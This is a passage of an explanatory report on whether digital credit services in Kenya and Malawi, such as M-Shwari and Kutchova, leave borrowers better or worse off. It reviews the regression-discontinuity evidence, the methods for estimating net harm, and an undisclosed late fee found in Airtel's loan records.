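# Measuring the welfare effects of AI services meant to help people: evidence from digital credit in East Africa

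## Digital credit and the question of net harm

Digital credit is small, short-term lending in which an algorithm approves the loan and the borrower receives and repays the money by phone. It took off in East Africa after November 2012, when the Commercial Bank of Africa (CBA) and the phone company Safaricom launched M-Shwari in Kenya. M-Shwari runs on M-PESA, Safaricom's service for storing and sending money by phone. Similar products followed in Tanzania and Rwanda. *Strengthening Resilience and Financial Health through Digital Credit* (Carboni, 2026), a report for the mobile operators' trade body GSMA, reports that a third of Kenyan adults and 22 percent of Ugandan adults borrowed from a mobile money provider in 2024. Kenya's outstanding digital loans reached KES 153.8 billion (about $1.18 billion) in June 2026, double the amount a year earlier, according to The Rio Times' *Kenya Digital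 Loan Book Doubles in a Year* (2026).

Economists have compared digital borrowers with similar people who went without, which is rare for an automated service used this widely. *The Impact of Digital Credit in Developing Economies* (Robinson, Park and Blumenstock, 2022) found only three rigorous studies with detailed results on borrowers' lives, one each from Kenya, Malawi and Nigeria. Nigeria is not in East Africa, but with so little evidence, anyone judging East African lending needs the Nigerian result too. All three studies bear on whether a service that its makers meant to help people can leave them worse off overall, and how to tell.

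### From application to repayment

M-Shwari is a good example because *How M-Shwari Works* (Cook and McKay, 2015) traces it step by step. A customer opens an account from the M-PESA menu in under a minute. She must accept nine pages of terms, which the bank posted only on a website that most customers could not open on their phones. The terms let Safaricom share her phone records with the bank and let the bank report her borrowing to credit bureaus.

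The bank then scores her. Safaricom's records cover her airtime purchases, her airtime advances, her M-PESA transactions and how long she has been a customer. Each variable is weighted by how well it predicts repayment, and the weighted points add up to her score. CBA had no M-Shwari borrowers at the start, so it based the first scorecard on how Safaricom customers had repaid small airtime advances. Under that scorecard, 6.1 percent of lending was still unpaid after 90 days. The bank rebuilt the scorecard using the behavior of M-Shwari customers, and by December 2014 the figure was 2.2 percent. It also ran an experiment on people the algorithm would have rejected. As a group, they were twice as risky, but the bank found a subset it could lend to and gave credit limits to about a million more customers. Even an accurate scorecard doesn't show whether loans help borrowers, because people can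 repay loans that did them no good.

ITU's *Use of telecommunications data for digital financial inclusion* describes how the phone company usually processes the raw data and the bank writes the rules that turn scores into credit limits. NCBA's *M-Shwari Key Facts Document* (2019) sets individual limits between KES 100 and KES 50,000 and provides for a review every 90 days (the lender, CBA, is now part of NCBA Group). Cook and McKay found that customers had to guess at the criteria because the bank did not publish them and kept changing them.

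The price is a flat fee of 7.5 percent, before tax, for up to 30 days. Someone who borrows KES 1,000 owes KES 1,075, whether she repays on day 3 or day 30. Over a year, paying this fee every 30 days comes to about 91 percent, or about 141 percent if the fees compound.

Repaying early may raise her limit. This is a standard feature of the business: first loans can be as small as $0.50 and grow as the borrower repays, according to Izaguirre, Arenaza and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible Digital Credit*. With no collateral to seize, the lender relies on the prospect of a bigger loan and on penalties. For a Kenyan who borrows KES 1,000 and pays nothing back, Cook and McKay's account of the penalties runs like this:

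| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 30 | KES 1,075 falls due. |
| 31 | The bank renews the loan for a month, adds a second 7.5 percent fee (taking the debt to about KES 1,150) and gives a first warning about the credit bureau. |
| 62 | The bank takes whatever she has in M-Shwari savings and warns her again. |
| 90 | She receives a final warning. |
| 120 | The bank reports her to the credit bureau and writes off the loan, though it keeps pursuing payment. |

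The late payment stays on her record for five years, though its status changes to "paid" if she clears the debt. Under NCBA's terms, the bank will also cut her loan limit and eventually cancel it. Her phone line and M-PESA account work much as before.

Safaricom's Fuliza, by contrast, is an overdraft, with 9.1 million active users. It charges a 1 percent access fee and, after three free days, a daily rate. It automatically takes repayment from the next money that arrives in the account, so borrowers have much less control over when they repay.

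### An automated service with a public promise

Whether M-Shwari's first scorecard counts as AI is debatable, since it was a weighted sum, simpler than most of what is now called AI. Researchers soon tried more complex methods. *Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Loan Repayment* (2017) applied a random forest, a machine-learning model that combines many decision trees, to phone records. A central bank survey found that half of Kenyan lenders had adopted AI and that 65 percent of those used it for credit scoring, according to Business Daily's *Credit risk assessment tops AI use by Kenyan lenders*. Among digital credit providers the share was 80 percent, according to TechTrendsKE's *How AI Credit Risk Scoring in Kenya Is Changing Who Gets Loans*. For the question of harm, the label matters less than the fact that software decides for millions of people and no human reviews the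 decision.

Both the companies and the regulator promised that M-Shwari would benefit its users. Safaricom (2012) said in its launch statement that the service would serve Kenya's "financial inclusion agenda", meaning access to formal saving and borrowing, and would target 12 million Kenyans without bank accounts. Speaking at the launch, the central bank's governor welcomed phone records as a kind of "information capital" for people with no title deed to pledge, and expected the cost of credit to fall (Ndung'u 2012, *Governor Ndung'u's Remarks at Launch of M-Shwari Product by CBA/Safaricom*). But he also said that "Financial inclusion is not an end in itself" and that its worth would depend on fair pricing and quality of service. M-Shwari was thus a beneficial-by-design service, a term for services whose stated purpose is to benefit their users, whether or not they do.

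Doubts about digital credit were public within five years. *Can digital credit work for development?* (Cheney 2017) reported that demand for M-Shwari peaked twice a day, before dawn, when women were preparing produce for market, and late at night, when men were betting on sports. Kate McKee of CGAP, a financial inclusion partnership housed at the World Bank, asked whether the loans were "welfare enhancing or temptation enabling", and said the truth was somewhere in between. By then the Gates Foundation was paying for a research network, the Digital Credit Observatory, to study the question. The Observatory funded seven of the eight studies in the review by Robinson and colleagues, two of whom directed the Observatory.

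### Three ways a loan can change a life

Consumption smoothing means keeping spending on food, medicine and school steady when income falls or an emergency strikes. A digital loan could help because the money arrives within minutes and the borrower repays it from later income. Most customers seem to have wanted this kind of help. FSD Kenya's *The Growth of M-Shwari in Kenya* (2016) cites surveys in which users saved and borrowed mainly to manage swings in their cash flow.

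A household is overindebted when its debts force it to cut essentials, borrow again or default. A digital loan could cause this by falling due before the borrower's income has recovered, leading her to borrow from a second app to repay the first. Surveys define overindebtedness in different ways, and Izaguirre and colleagues note that no definition is universally accepted.

If a borrower leaves a digital loan unpaid for some months, the lender can report her to a credit reference bureau. Other lenders and some employers can see this report, called a default listing, and it can prevent her from later getting a bank loan or a job.

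### Welfare and net harm

Studies of digital credit measure welfare, or how well people's lives go, by consumption, resilience to shocks, debt, income and subjective well-being (people's own reports of life satisfaction, mood or depression). One of these can change without the others. The Nigerian trial in *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2022) tracked income and spending, resilience, women's economic empowerment and subjective well-being as separate outcomes, so an overall verdict depends on how the reader weighs them.

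A service does net harm if it leaves the people it reaches worse off in total than they would have been without it. If Y₁ is one person's welfare with the service and Y₀ is her welfare without it, the effect on her is Y₁ − Y₀. Net harm means that the sum of these effects over everyone the service reaches is negative. The sum excludes the lender's profit.

Complaints can't show whether digital credit does net harm, though people often take them as evidence that it does. Borrowers who gained from a loan have little reason to complain, and some who lost can't work out whom to complain to, since a loan may pass through a phone company, an app and a bank. Having few complaints doesn't rule out net harm either. Complaints can still reveal a real wrong, such as a hidden fee, that deserves fixing whatever the net effect.

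A high default rate is also a poor guide to whether borrowers are harmed, because it measures lenders' losses. Carboni reports that lenders commonly plan for 30 to 40 percent of loans to default, and they price accordingly. A borrower who defaults on KES 500 and loses only access to the app may be better off for having borrowed. Meanwhile, the lender counts a borrower who skips meals to repay on time as a success. The harm from default depends on its consequences, and Robinson and colleagues expect it to be much larger where credit bureaus are strong.

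A service can also harm some users while bringing larger gains to others. Suppose that of 1,000 borrowers, 900 each gain the equivalent of KES 200 and 100 each lose KES 1,000. The gains total KES 180,000 and the losses KES 100,000, so the service does no net harm, although a tenth of its users would have been better off without it. If those 100 each lose KES 2,000 instead, the total turns negative. It also turns negative at the original figures if they are in households already cutting meals and each shilling they lose counts double, which is a defensible way to count. The pattern is realistic. In a 2026 Focus Note that draws on 405 studies of lending to low-income people, CGAP concludes that the same loan can speed up a capable entrepreneur's growth, do nothing for a subsistence household and push a vulnerable borrower into a debt spiral.

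### Comparing borrowers with what would have happened

Net harm is difficult to measure because nobody can observe the counterfactual, Y₀, which is what would have happened to the same people without the service. Suppose a vegetable seller borrows KES 1,000 when her child falls ill, repays it, and ends the month KES 300 poorer than she began. If she would have sold her stock at a loss without the loan and ended the month KES 800 poorer, the loan saved her KES 500, even though it looks harmful.

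Comparing borrowers with non-borrowers gives a biased measure of what credit does, because people who choose to borrow differ from those who don't in ways that also affect how their lives go. The early evidence for microcredit, the small loans that Bangladesh's Grameen Bank made famous, came from such comparisons, and borrowers looked healthier and wealthier. Randomized trials in seven countries between 2003 and 2012 found no clear evidence that the loans reduced poverty, according to CGAP. Digital credit adds a second source of bias, since an algorithm picks the applicants most likely to repay.

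In a randomized trial, chance decides who gets the service. Suppose a lender randomly approves half of 2,000 applicants. Three months later, the approved group spends an average of KES 3,100 a week on food and the rejected group KES 3,000, so the estimated effect is KES 100. This estimate has a margin of error. If weekly food spending has a standard deviation of KES 1,500, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly KES −30 to +230, so the trial can't rule out a small fall in spending. A result that is "not statistically significant" is therefore weaker than a finding of no effect, which matters a good deal when the loans are worth a few dollars.

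Lenders rarely agree to assign loans at random. A regression discontinuity instead uses a cutoff the lender already has, and compares people just above it with people just below, who are otherwise alike. Suppose a lender approves anyone scoring 600 or more. If 30 percent of applicants scoring 599 miss a school fee payment and only 25 percent of those scoring 600 do, the loan probably accounts for the gap. The method fails if applicants can raise their own scores past the cutoff, so M-Shwari's secrecy about its scoring, though it left customers guessing, helps researchers. The result holds only for marginal borrowers, people close enough to the cutoff that a small shift in it would change their access. A loan may affect someone who scores 800 or 400 quite differently. The Kenyan and Malawian studies use this design.

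In both designs, many people who can get a loan never take one. Studies therefore usually report the intention-to-treat effect, which is the average effect of the offer on everyone who receives it, whether or not they borrow. Suppose a lender offers loans to 1,000 people chosen at random and 400 of them borrow. A year later, the savings of all 1,000 average KES 40 less than those of a similar group without the offer, so the intention-to-treat effect is −KES 40. If the offer affected only those who borrowed, it reduced their savings by KES 100 on average, which is KES 40 divided by the share who borrowed, 0.4. A regulator deciding whether to allow the product in a new district would want the first figure, while a person deciding whether to borrow would care more about the second. Comparing only the 400 borrowers with the other group would bring back the selection problem, because people who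 choose to borrow may differ from those who decline.

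## M-Shwari in Kenya: small loans and the ability to absorb shocks

Within two years of its launch in 2012, M-Shwari had 4.5 million active users, nearly a fifth of Kenya's adults. Its standard loan lasted 30 days and carried a 7.5 percent fee, and a first loan could be as small as KES 100, about a dollar at the time.

The main hope for such loans is that they help households keep their consumption steady after a shock, such as an illness or a bad harvest. Kenyans could already do this by phone, because M-PESA made it cheap for relatives to send money in a crisis. Households that didn't use M-PESA cut their consumption by 7 percent after a shock, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Effects of Mobile Money on Household Financial Resilience in Kenya*. A digital loan could help people whose relatives have nothing to send, but they must repay it within a month.

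In *Fintech and Household Resilience to Shocks* (2019), Bharadwaj, Jack and Suri tested whether M-Shwari loans help by comparing customers the bank had narrowly approved with customers it had narrowly turned down. The final version, by Suri, Bharadwaj and Jack (2021), appeared in the *Journal of Development Economics* under the same title.

### A secret score and a cutoff

The bank's software scores each customer when she opens an account, whether or not she wants a loan. If her score is above zero, she gets a credit limit; otherwise, her limit is zero. She sees the limit but not the score. Narayanan, Suri and Bharadwaj (2026) explain in *Interest Rate Caps, Competition, and Strategic Borrowing* that the bank never updates the score, although the limit changes as she saves, borrows and repays.

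About 1.1 million people opened accounts between January and March 2015, and about 156,000 of them had scores between −9 and 10. The bank drew a random sample of 6,000 people from this group. It didn't know where its customers lived, so the researchers surveyed them by phone between September 2016 and January 2017, and reached 4,136. By then the customers had held their accounts for at least 18 months. They were 30 years old on average, and slightly over half were women. Many were short of money, and the average customer had less than KES 2 of airtime on more than 100 days in the six months before signing up.

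To confirm that people on the two sides of the cutoff were alike, Bharadwaj and colleagues compared them on about twenty characteristics, including age, schooling, land, airtime use and M-PESA balances, and found no significant jump at the cutoff in any of them. They then estimated this equation for each outcome:

Yᵢ = α + βDᵢ + γ₁(Xᵢ − c) + γ₂(Xᵢ − c)Dᵢ + εᵢ

- Yᵢ is the outcome for person i. For example, it could be 1 if her household gave up some expense after a shock and 0 if it didn't.
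- Dᵢ is 1 if her score was above the cutoff when she opened the account, and 0 otherwise.
- Xᵢ is her score and c is the cutoff, so Xᵢ − c is her distance from it.
- α is the predicted outcome for someone right at the cutoff whom the bank has turned down.
- γ₁ is the slope below the cutoff, meaning how much the outcome changes with each extra point of score. γ₂ is the amount by which the slope above the cutoff differs.
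- εᵢ stands for everything else that affects her outcome.
- β is the vertical gap between the two fitted lines where they meet the cutoff. It is the estimated effect of approval.

Since β counts approved customers who never borrowed, it is an intention-to-treat effect.

### Borrowing, spending and debt above the cutoff

The table gives the main estimates. The last column is the 95 percent margin of error, calculated from the reported standard errors.

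| Outcome | Average below the cutoff | Effect of approval | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took an M-Shwari loan within 18 months (bank records) | 29.9% | +24.3 points | ±5.3 |
| Total M-Shwari borrowing over 18 months (bank records) | KES 1,513 | +KES 1,003 | ±874 |
| Had a loan from any source (survey) | 45.5% | +10.6 points | ±6.1 |
| Total debt (survey) | KES 14,623 | +KES 1,758 | ±7,222 |
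| Gave up some expense after a shock | 67.9% | −6.3 points | ±5.9 |
| Spent anything on education | 77.1% | +5.8 points | ±5.3 |
| Current savings balance | KES 7,868 | +KES 244 | ±1,634 |
| Interest paid, as a share of one day's household spending | 59% | +22 points | ±30 |

Approval clearly led people to borrow more, and most of the M-Shwari credit seems to have been additional rather than a replacement for other loans. In the phone survey, approval raised M-Shwari borrowing by 13.3 points and borrowing from any source by 10.6, a difference well within the margin of error. Robinson and colleagues also found no drop in loans from banks, microfinance lenders, savings groups, friends or moneylenders when they looked at each separately. They suspected that M-Shwari replaced other loans to some extent, because bank records showed a 24-point rise in M-Shwari borrowing while the survey showed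 a rise of only about 10 points in all borrowing. But those two figures aren't directly comparable, because people underreport small loans in surveys.

Nearly 90 percent of households had suffered at least one shock in the previous six months, such as a death in the family, theft, crop pests or the loss of a job. Of the affected households below the cutoff, 68 percent had given up some expense as a result. Loan approval lowered that share by 6.3 percentage points, the study's main result, so most such households above the cutoff still had to cut back.

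The evidence for the education result is weaker. About 11 percent of the people surveyed had taken a loan from some lender for school fees, nearly as many as had borrowed for emergencies, so part of the rise may come from loans spent directly on schooling. The researchers also suggest that households used loans for emergencies such as medicine and no longer had to use money meant for school. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers tested nine categories of spending. If M-Shwari had no effect on any of them and the tests were independent, there would still be a 37 percent chance that at least one would look significant at the 5 percent level. After the standard correction, the education result is not significant (p = 0.74). The researchers doubt that the correction means much here, since they never expected small loans to change spending in every category. However, when they looked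 only at scores from −4 to 5, approved households were 8 percentage points more likely to have taken a child out of school after a shock, though this too could be chance.

The study detected no effect on savings or assets, but the margin of error for savings balances includes a fall of almost KES 1,400, or 18 percent, so an effect on savings can't be ruled out. Borrowers' interest payments averaged only 1.2 percent of their annual consumption, which makes a widespread debt crisis in this group unlikely. That average can't rule out serious trouble for a few borrowers, however, and about 7 percent of first loans ended in default.

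### Could loans of five dollars do this?

Approval led an extra 24.3 people in every 100 to borrow, and 6.3 fewer in every 100 to give up an expense. If all of the benefit went to the extra borrowers, each of them became about 26 points less likely to give something up (6.3 ÷ 24.3). The researchers don't report this figure, which is a rough calculation from two of theirs. These borrowers' chance of giving up an expense would have fallen from about 68 percent to about 42 percent. That is a lot to expect from an average loan of KES 480 (under $5), which was less than a household spent in a day.

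Several points make the result more believable. The extra borrowers each took out several loans, worth about $42 in total over 18 months by Robinson and colleagues' calculation. The survey question was yes-or-no, so a household that could pay for the one prescription it would otherwise have skipped counts as a full success. The 26-point figure is also based on the assumption that approval did nothing for people who would have borrowed anyway, but it gave them credit sooner. If the roughly 54 percent of people above the cutoff who borrowed all benefited equally, the effect per borrower would be closer to 12 points. Approval could even help people who never borrow, if knowing they can get credit makes them willing to spend their savings in an emergency.

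The imprecision of the estimates is a bigger worry than the size of the loans. The confidence interval for the headline effect runs from a fall of 12.2 points to a fall of 0.4, or from about 50 points to about 2 per extra borrower. With a standard error of 3 points, any estimate smaller than about 5.9 would not have been significant. If the true effect was 2 points, the study could have found a significant effect only by overestimating it. When the researchers narrowed the band to scores from −4 to 5, halving the sample, the estimate fell to 5.2 points and was no longer significant. But a smaller sample would also make a real effect less likely to be significant, and the estimates for skipped meals and medical care grew in the narrower band.

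The raw averages are harder to square with the headline. Of everyone surveyed, 63.3 percent of people above the cutoff had cut spending in response to a shock, compared with 62.8 percent of people below it. The regression can still find a gap of 6.3 points at the cutoff, but only if cutting back becomes more common as scores rise on at least one side of it. That would be an odd pattern, because one would expect people with higher scores to be slightly better off. It may be real, or it may be noise that two straight lines have turned into a jump. (The raw averages include the tenth of households that had no shock, but that share was about the same on both sides, so it doesn't explain the discrepancy.)

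Approved households were slightly more likely to have coped with a shock by selling assets or leaving a job, but each difference was less than 3 percentage points and neither was statistically significant. Their total consumption was about the same as that of households below the cutoff.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also report that the loans helped most with health shocks, which would fit borrowing for medicine. They base this on a result labeled "disease", where approval brought an extra 8.8 points of protection. But the survey listed both crop disease and household illness as shocks, and the result labeled "illness" shows no extra protection. The loans may have helped most when pests hit crops.

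These results suggest a modest benefit that could easily be smaller than 6.3 points. The study found no sign of harm to the average household near the cutoff, though it had little power to detect a small harm. It also reports no results on subjective well-being, so it can't show whether borrowers' extra security came with worry about repayment.

### Rejected customers who qualified later

About 30 percent of the people the bank turned down had borrowed from M-Shwari within 18 months. People who were turned down could earn a credit limit by saving in their M-Shwari accounts. In a second set of bank records, on people who opened accounts in early 2016, customers below the cutoff had no loans in January or February. Their limits began to rise in April, and those who qualified soon had limits much like those of customers above the cutoff. The lower group still borrowed less often for the rest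 of the period, but the gap had narrowed.

Both groups had an M-Shwari account, and the rejected group had a reason to save in it. The study therefore compares people who got credit at once with people who had to save first and often got credit later, rather than people with and without M-Shwari. Those later loans make the measured effect of credit too small, whether credit helps people or harms them.

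The timing makes the main result more puzzling. Households reported shocks from the six months before the survey, a period that for most of them began a year or more after the bank had scored them. By then, many people below the cutoff could also borrow. The gap in access had mostly closed, yet it would have had to produce a 6.3-point difference in coping, unless the earlier loans had lasting effects that didn't show up in savings or assets.

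Other events affected both groups during the study. From April to June 2016, a promotion rewarded customers for saving and repaying. *Improving Financial Inclusion through Digital Savings and Credit* (Bharadwaj and Suri, 2020) found that the promotion raised saving only while it ran but raised borrowing well after it ended. It may have helped some rejected customers qualify for loans. The surveys began in the month Kenya capped interest rates, though M-Shwari's fee was exempt.

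### The people the survey missed

Interviewers failed to reach 31 percent of the sample. Such losses, called attrition, bias a result when the people who drop out fared differently from those who stay. Bharadwaj and colleagues were reassured because attrition on the two sides of the cutoff differed by only 0.3 percentage points.

Even if equal numbers are missing from the approved and rejected groups, they may not be the same kinds of people. A borrower who has defaulted has a reason to ignore calls from strangers or change her number, and approval creates more borrowers. Those missing from the rejected group may just have been busy. If approval made the 69 percent who answered 6.3 points less likely to cut back, it would have to make the missing 31 percent about 14 points more likely to do so for the average effect to be zero. A harm that large isn't especially likely, but no one can rule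 it out without another source of data on the missing customers. An evaluator who wanted to detect harm would start with them, because phone surveys are likely to miss the borrowers whom a loan has hurt most.

### Borrowers far from the cutoff

The sample came from the middle of the score distribution and represented about 15 percent of new accounts. Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Impact of Digital Credit on Kenyan Households' Resilience to Financial Shocks* notes that results could differ for borrowers with other characteristics, and there are good reasons to expect that they would.

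People with higher scores get larger limits and borrow more. In the 2016 records, the average customer borrowed about KES 8,300 in 13 months, more than two and a half times as much as customers near the cutoff. Larger loans can cover larger emergencies, but someone with a limit of KES 10,000 also has more room to get into difficulty when a loan falls due. Customers near the cutoff almost always borrowed as much as the bank would let them, which suggests that they wanted more. The study provides no evidence that lending to people with much lower scores would help them.

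The result is therefore better evidence about the effect of moving the cutoff slightly than about whether M-Shwari does net harm across all its users. Many of those users look quite different from the marginal borrowers of 2015. People Daily's *Fuliza powers Safaricom's lending growth as disbursements hit Ksh1.47T* (2026) reports that M-Shwari lent KES 95.1 billion in the year to March 2026 and had seven million active users, or roughly KES 13,600 per user. Borrowers also pay more because the government has charged a 20 percent tax on the fee since the 2021/22 financial year, according to NCBA's *Change of Excise Duty Collection Process FAQs* (2024). The cost of a loan is now 9 percent.

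Newer evidence covers the whole country but comes from a weaker method. Kirui, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Can Digital Financial Services Improve Household Coping Capacity?*, matched users of digital finance with similar non-users in national surveys from 2019, 2021 and 2024. People who borrowed from mobile providers, through products such as Fuliza, were 1.2 percentage points less likely to have trouble getting medical care, but not reliably less likely to go without food. People who saved through mobile money, which the researchers define to include M-Shwari, were 3.3 points less likely to have trouble getting medical care and 1.9 points less likely to go without food. Borrowers from lending apps were 6.5 points less likely to make their money last until their next income arrived.

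Matching adjusts only for differences that the surveys recorded. People who save may be more careful with money or have some to spare, and people who turn to lending apps may already be in trouble. So these figures can't show that saving protects households or that apps hurt them. They are consistent with loans helping a little at best, and they are a reason not to assume that a result for M-Shwari holds for other digital credit.

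### The loan histories that the bank withheld

The bank gave the researchers records for 5,000 of the 6,000 people in their sample. The records included the phone data used to calculate each person's credit score, whether they had borrowed, and the number and amount of their loans. The bank added the other 1,000 people later because so many in the original group hadn't answered the phone, and it supplied only their scores and phone numbers. It didn't provide the full history of loans and credit limits for anyone in the survey.

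The bank worried that the researchers could combine complete loan histories with the wide range of personal characteristics in the survey and build better credit scores than its own. As a compromise, it offered full histories for about 10,000 customers who had opened accounts a year later and had not been surveyed. Just under 1,500 of them had scores near the cutoff. The 2016 records described above, which show when rejected customers qualified, come from this second group.

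One set of customers had detailed loan histories and another had detailed information about their lives, and nobody outside the bank could link the two. With both kinds of data on the same people, the researchers could have checked how much access actually differed between customers above and below the cutoff during the six months in which the shocks occurred. They could also have checked whether people who rolled over their loans, or borrowed to the limit every month, were cutting back on food. These customers are the most likely to be harmed, and an average across everyone near the cutoff can hide that harm.

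Narayanan and colleagues faced a similar restriction in their 2026 paper, which used M-Shwari data under a non-disclosure agreement. They had loan records for one sample of customers and savings records for another, and the bank would not let them link the two because it feared they could reconstruct its scoring rules. The bank has a fair interest in protecting its scoring model, and it let economists study its customers when most lenders don't, but it also decided which questions about those customers outsiders could answer.

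## Kutchova in Malawi: satisfied borrowers, late repayment and an undisclosed fee

Brailovskaya, Dupas and Robinson (2024), in *Is Digital Credit Filling a Hole or Digging a Hole?*, could link full loan histories to survey answers, which the M-Shwari researchers could not. The phone company Airtel gave them its records of every loan from Kutchova, its digital credit product in Malawi, between July 2019 and May 2020, and they surveyed some of the same customers. Like the M-Shwari researchers, they compared people just above and just below a credit score cutoff. They found no sign that access to the loans hurt the average customer. They also found that Airtel was charging a late fee five times as high as the one it published.

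### A loan of $1.40

Airtel runs Kutchova with FDH Bank, which funds the loans. At a relaunch in December 2017, the bank's managing director said every Malawian stood to benefit, because people in remote areas have phones even where the bank can't reach them (Nyasa Times, *Airtel Malawi, FDH Bank relaunch Kutchova loan*, 2017). The lender then ran short of money, and the product was inactive until Airtel relaunched it in July 2019.

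Two-thirds of the customers who qualified in 2019 had a limit of MWK 1,000 (about $1.40), enough for a kilogram of rice or maize flour but not quite enough for a course of malaria treatment. The fee is 10 percent, and the loan is due after 15 days (officially 7, plus 8 days of grace). A customer who pays the fee every 15 days for a year pays about 243 percent of the amount borrowed in fees. Withdrawing the loan in cash costs roughly another 8 percent, so a borrower who withdraws MWK 1,000 receives about MWK 920 and owes MWK 1,100 two weeks later.

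An outside firm used mobile money records to estimate the "predicted profitability" of about 590,000 Airtel customers who had not borrowed from Kutchova before, then converted each estimate into a score between 374 and 912. Airtel made everyone who scored at least 834 eligible, about 44,000 people. It chose that cutoff based on how much the bank could lend, so the cutoff doesn't mark the point at which loans become risky for borrowers. The bank's money still ran short again, and just under 27,000 customers got access in 2019.

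### What access changed

The researchers compared customers scoring 827 to 833 with customers scoring 834 to 842 who had the MWK 1,000 limit, about 10,800 people. They tried to phone a sample of these customers, mostly in March and early April 2020, and reached about 70 percent. They kept the call short and left out spending and employment as outcomes, since they didn't expect such small loans to affect either.

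Eligibility raised the share of people who borrowed from Kutchova by 34 percentage points, from almost zero. The table gives the other main estimates, with 95 percent margins of error.

| Outcome | Average below the cutoff | Effect of eligibility | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total Kutchova borrowing since July 2019 | $0.02 | +$2.24 | ±$0.55 |
| Satisfied with own financial well-being | 55% | +12 points | ±8 points |
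| Financial security index | 0.38 | −0.02 | ±0.08 |
| Took some other loan in the past three months | 59% | +7 points | ±10 points |
| Amount borrowed elsewhere in the past three months | $29.87 | +$1.28 | ±$11.60 |
| Used Kutchova to cope with a shock | 0% | 0 points | under 1 point |

The rise in satisfaction is the one clear benefit, and it is suspiciously large. If it came entirely from the third of people who borrowed, their satisfaction rate would have risen by about 35 percentage points (12 ÷ 0.34), from 55 percent to 90 percent. They borrowed less than $6 each, on average, over nine months. Perhaps customers who never borrowed also liked knowing that they could.

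There are other reasons for caution. The plain averages on the two sides of the cutoff were 55 and 60 percent, a gap less than half the size of the estimate. The effect was also significant only among men, and one check of the design went wrong for them. Men just above the cutoff appeared to earn about $80 a month less than men just below it, though the two groups' averages differ by only $4. The researchers adjust for income, and one odd result in 16 checks could be chance. But the result suggests that lines fitted to such a narrow band of scores can produce jumps that aren't there.

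The financial security index combines more concrete questions, such as whether the household could pay for health care, bills and school fees, whether it was cutting back on food, and how prepared it felt for an emergency. Access to Kutchova had no measurable effect on the index.

In Kenya, by contrast, access to M-Shwari made households less likely to give up an expense after a shock. Brailovskaya and colleagues attribute the difference to loan size. Eligibility for Kutchova added about $2 of borrowing per person, compared with roughly $10 for M-Shwari. When they asked people how much money they would have needed to cope fully with a shock, the median answer was $26 and the average was $208. Borrowers used Kutchova mostly for everyday things, with 29 percent buying airtime, 20 percent buying food and about 20 percent putting the money into a business or farm. Under 3 percent used it for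 a medical emergency.

The explanation is plausible, though a typical M-Shwari loan near the cutoff wouldn't cover a $26 shock either. The researchers in Kenya also asked a broader question, whether households had given up any expense, while those in Malawi asked whether people had used Kutchova to deal with a shock.

The survey could not have detected a small loss. The estimated effect of the loans was a $5 rise in total savings and an $11 fall in the part that people could easily draw on. Neither estimate was statistically significant, and both were larger than the loans themselves. Borrowers paid an average of $1.73 each in late fees, far too little to show up in data this noisy.

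### Late repayment and the fee

The loan records are much more precise. They cover 55,601 loans, including those to returning customers. Borrowers repaid 38 percent of the loans in full and on time, 47 percent in full but late, 4 percent only in part and 11 percent not at all. Those who paid late repaid an average of 127 percent of what they had borrowed, compared with 110 percent for those who paid on time.

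Airtel's published terms set a late fee of 2.5 percent of the outstanding balance every 15 days, up to three times. In the records, the fee was 12.5 percent of the loan on the first missed deadline and another 10 percent after 15 more days. The extra came from charging the 10 percent loan fee again, on top of the published 2.5 percent. For a loan of MWK 1,000, the difference looks like this:

| When the borrower repays | Owed under the published terms | Owed in practice |
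|---|---|---|
| By day 15 | MWK 1,100 | MWK 1,100 |
| Days 16 to 30 | about MWK 1,128 | MWK 1,225 |
| Days 31 to 45 | about MWK 1,155 | MWK 1,325 |
| After day 45 | about MWK 1,183 | MWK 1,325 |

M-Shwari, like Airtel, charges its loan fee a second time when a borrower is late. But five of the eight digital credit products that Robinson and colleagues compared had no late fee.

A first-time borrower had no way to learn the real late fee before taking the loan. The phone menu didn't mention late fees. About 22 hours before the deadline, Airtel sent a text message saying the fee was 12.5 percent, but by then the borrower had usually spent the money. The website still listed 2.5 percent in November 2021, more than two years after the relaunch. The researchers had worked with Airtel on the relaunch, but they discovered the real fee only at the end of the study, when they received the loan data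 and added up what people had paid.

Many borrowers paid the late fee even though they had the money to repay on time. When the deadline passes, Airtel adds the 12.5 percent fee and then takes what it can from the borrower's mobile money account. Repayments jumped just after the deadline, and borrowers cleared about a fifth of late loans within a day. Someone with MWK 1,300 in her account could have saved MWK 125 by sending the payment a few minutes earlier. Airtel's published answers to customers' questions said it would start collecting automatically after 7 days, before any late fee applied. As far as the researchers could tell, it waited until the fee was due.

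Nearly half of all borrowers repaid late at least twice, and 16 percent paid the maximum fee at least twice.

Defaulting could be cheaper than paying late. Defaulters kept the money, though they lost access to Kutchova. Airtel warned late payers that it would report them to a credit bureau, but its staff told the researchers that it had reported nobody as of January 2023.

### A phone lesson that increased borrowing

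If borrowers paid late because they didn't understand the terms, explaining the terms should help. Only 29 percent of borrowers knew the basic fee, and fewer than half knew when the loan was due or that there was a late fee. Just after the relaunch, and before they knew about the real late fee, Brailovskaya and colleagues tested a lesson in a randomized trial with 26,467 newly eligible customers. They split the customers into four groups of about 6,600 each, according to J-PAL's *Digital Credit Literacy Campaign in Malawi*, a summary by a research network that specializes in such trials:

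- The lesson group received an automated call lasting about 15 minutes, plus three text messages about loan terms.
- A second group received only the text messages.
- A third group received a 3-minute call that mentioned Kutchova but gave no information about its cost. It shows whether a reminder that the product exists is enough to change behavior.
- The fourth group received nothing.

Customers who finished either call earned MWK 500 of airtime, and about half of each group took part. In the lesson, listeners followed a shopkeeper named Mary, who needed MWK 10,000 to restock. They pressed keys to answer questions about the 10 percent fee, the due date, the cost of withdrawing cash, late fees and credit bureaus. They also heard that small loans add up over a year and that Mary could borrow from her sister instead. The lesson used the late fee in the published terms, 2.5 percent.

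People learned from it. Two to three months later, the lesson group was 18 points more likely than the group that received nothing to know the loan fee and 16 points more likely to know the due date. The text messages alone taught people almost nothing. But the lesson group also borrowed more over the following nine months:

| Outcome after nine months | No contact | Effect of the lesson | p-value | Corrected for 15 tests |
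|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took a Kutchova loan | 40.6% | +1.9 points | 0.011 | 0.058 |
| Amount borrowed | $6.58 | +$0.58 | 0.029 | 0.090 |
| Repaid a given loan on time | 41.3% | +1.6 points | 0.199 | 0.349 |
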